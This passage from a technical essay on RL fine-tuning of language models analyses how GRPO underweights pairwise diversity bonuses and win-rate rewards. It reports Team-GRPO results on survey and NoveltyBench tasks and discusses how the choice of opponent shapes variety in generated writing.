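A diversity bonus works very differently. If two samples in a group differ, both receive a higher bonus. A sample that stands out therefore raises the rewards of the others, and GRPO counts this against it. A bonus for differences between pairs keeps only

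(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of its proper weight. This is zero with two samples, a third with four and 43% with eight. With two samples, the reason is easy to see, because both receive the same bonus and it disappears when GRPO compares their rewards.

Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In one experiment, the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and its answers were meant to match the distribution of opinions there. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, and on 97% of the test questions the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, lowered the error to 0.08. With eight samples, GRPO's error was 0.18 and Team-GRPO's was again 0.08.

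They also trained on open-ended requests, with a reward that multiplied each answer's quality by a bonus for being different. They then drew ten answers to each prompt in NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety. Its utility score adds up the quality of the answers that are new.

| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
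| GRPO, two samples | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, two samples | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, eight samples | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained by GRPO with two samples answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. Giving the bonus more weight made this worse.

These results alone do not show that win-rate rewards are flawed, because win rates serve a different purpose from diversity bonuses. A diversity bonus is meant to raise the group's total reward, and GRPO works against this. A win rate is only meant to identify the better texts, since it cannot change the total, and GRPO does this correctly. Team-GRPO fixes the problem with diversity bonuses by crediting each sample with the change it causes in the group's mean reward. For win rates this change is always zero, so Team-GRPO would stop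 win-rate training altogether.

The finding matters for a recipe that combines the win rate with an additive diversity bonus. In a group of eight, the win rate gets 1.14 times its proper weight and the bonus gets 0.43 times, so the bonus counts three eighths as much as intended relative to the win rate. Multiplying the bonus's coefficient by 8/3 would restore the balance, but with two samples per group, no coefficient would.

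### What happens to variety in writing

Neither design rewards variety for its own sake. The average win rate against a fixed anchor is highest when the policy always writes the text with the best chance of winning. If quality follows a single scale, training against rivals from the group favors the same text. Gao and colleagues' results give an idea of how much variety can be lost. When the diversity bonus had a very small weight, so that GRPO trained almost entirely for quality, the model gave 3.10 distinct answers, down from 4.33 before training.

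An anchor that has become too weak may preserve some variety by accident. Suppose two texts are one quality unit apart and equally likely under the starting policy, and the penalty has strength 0.1. If the anchor is halfway between them in quality, the best policy favours the better text by about 12 to 1. If the anchor is three units below their midpoint, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1. This is a poor way to protect variety, because the policy also learns less about quality, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly undoes the effect.

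Rivals sampled from the current policy improve as it does, so the pressure towards the best text lasts longer than with a fixed reference. Comparing samples within a group can reduce variety, but not necessarily quickly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the policy lost little entropy when training added criteria gradually, although its stories could still have become more alike in plot.

The von Neumann winner keeps a variety of styles only in special cases. If 60% of readers prefer style A to style B and there is no other style, the winner writes only in style A, and the other 40% of readers never get the style they prefer. With a penalty of strength 0.1 and a starting policy that wrote both styles equally often, the result would be 73% A and 27% B, whether the reward used a fixed anchor or rivals from the group.

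That result requires the judge to choose A 60% of the time, as the readers do. A judge that always sides with the majority would raise the share of A to more than 99%. Developers who want to keep minority styles should therefore check how often the judge's verdict varies when readers disagree, because a judge whose verdict rarely varies can remove most of the variety before the choice of opponent has any effect.

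When preferences form a cycle, the von Neumann winner contains several styles, but training within the group may never produce a policy that writes all of them at once. This training can also eliminate a style permanently. If the policy writes style C only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no text in that style. In those groups, the update cannot reinforce C for beating the common style A. A stored anchor in style C would not bring C back, because it would reward B, which beats C. The developer would need an anchor in style A and enough samples for C to appear at least occasionally.

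A fairly simple test would show how the choice of opponent affects variety. A developer could train one policy against stored texts and another against samples from its own group, using the same judge, prompts and penalty, and then count the distinct answers each gives at equal quality. Any training for quality reduces variety, so this comparison would isolate the opponent's effect. For stories, the count should cover differences in plot and style as well as wording.
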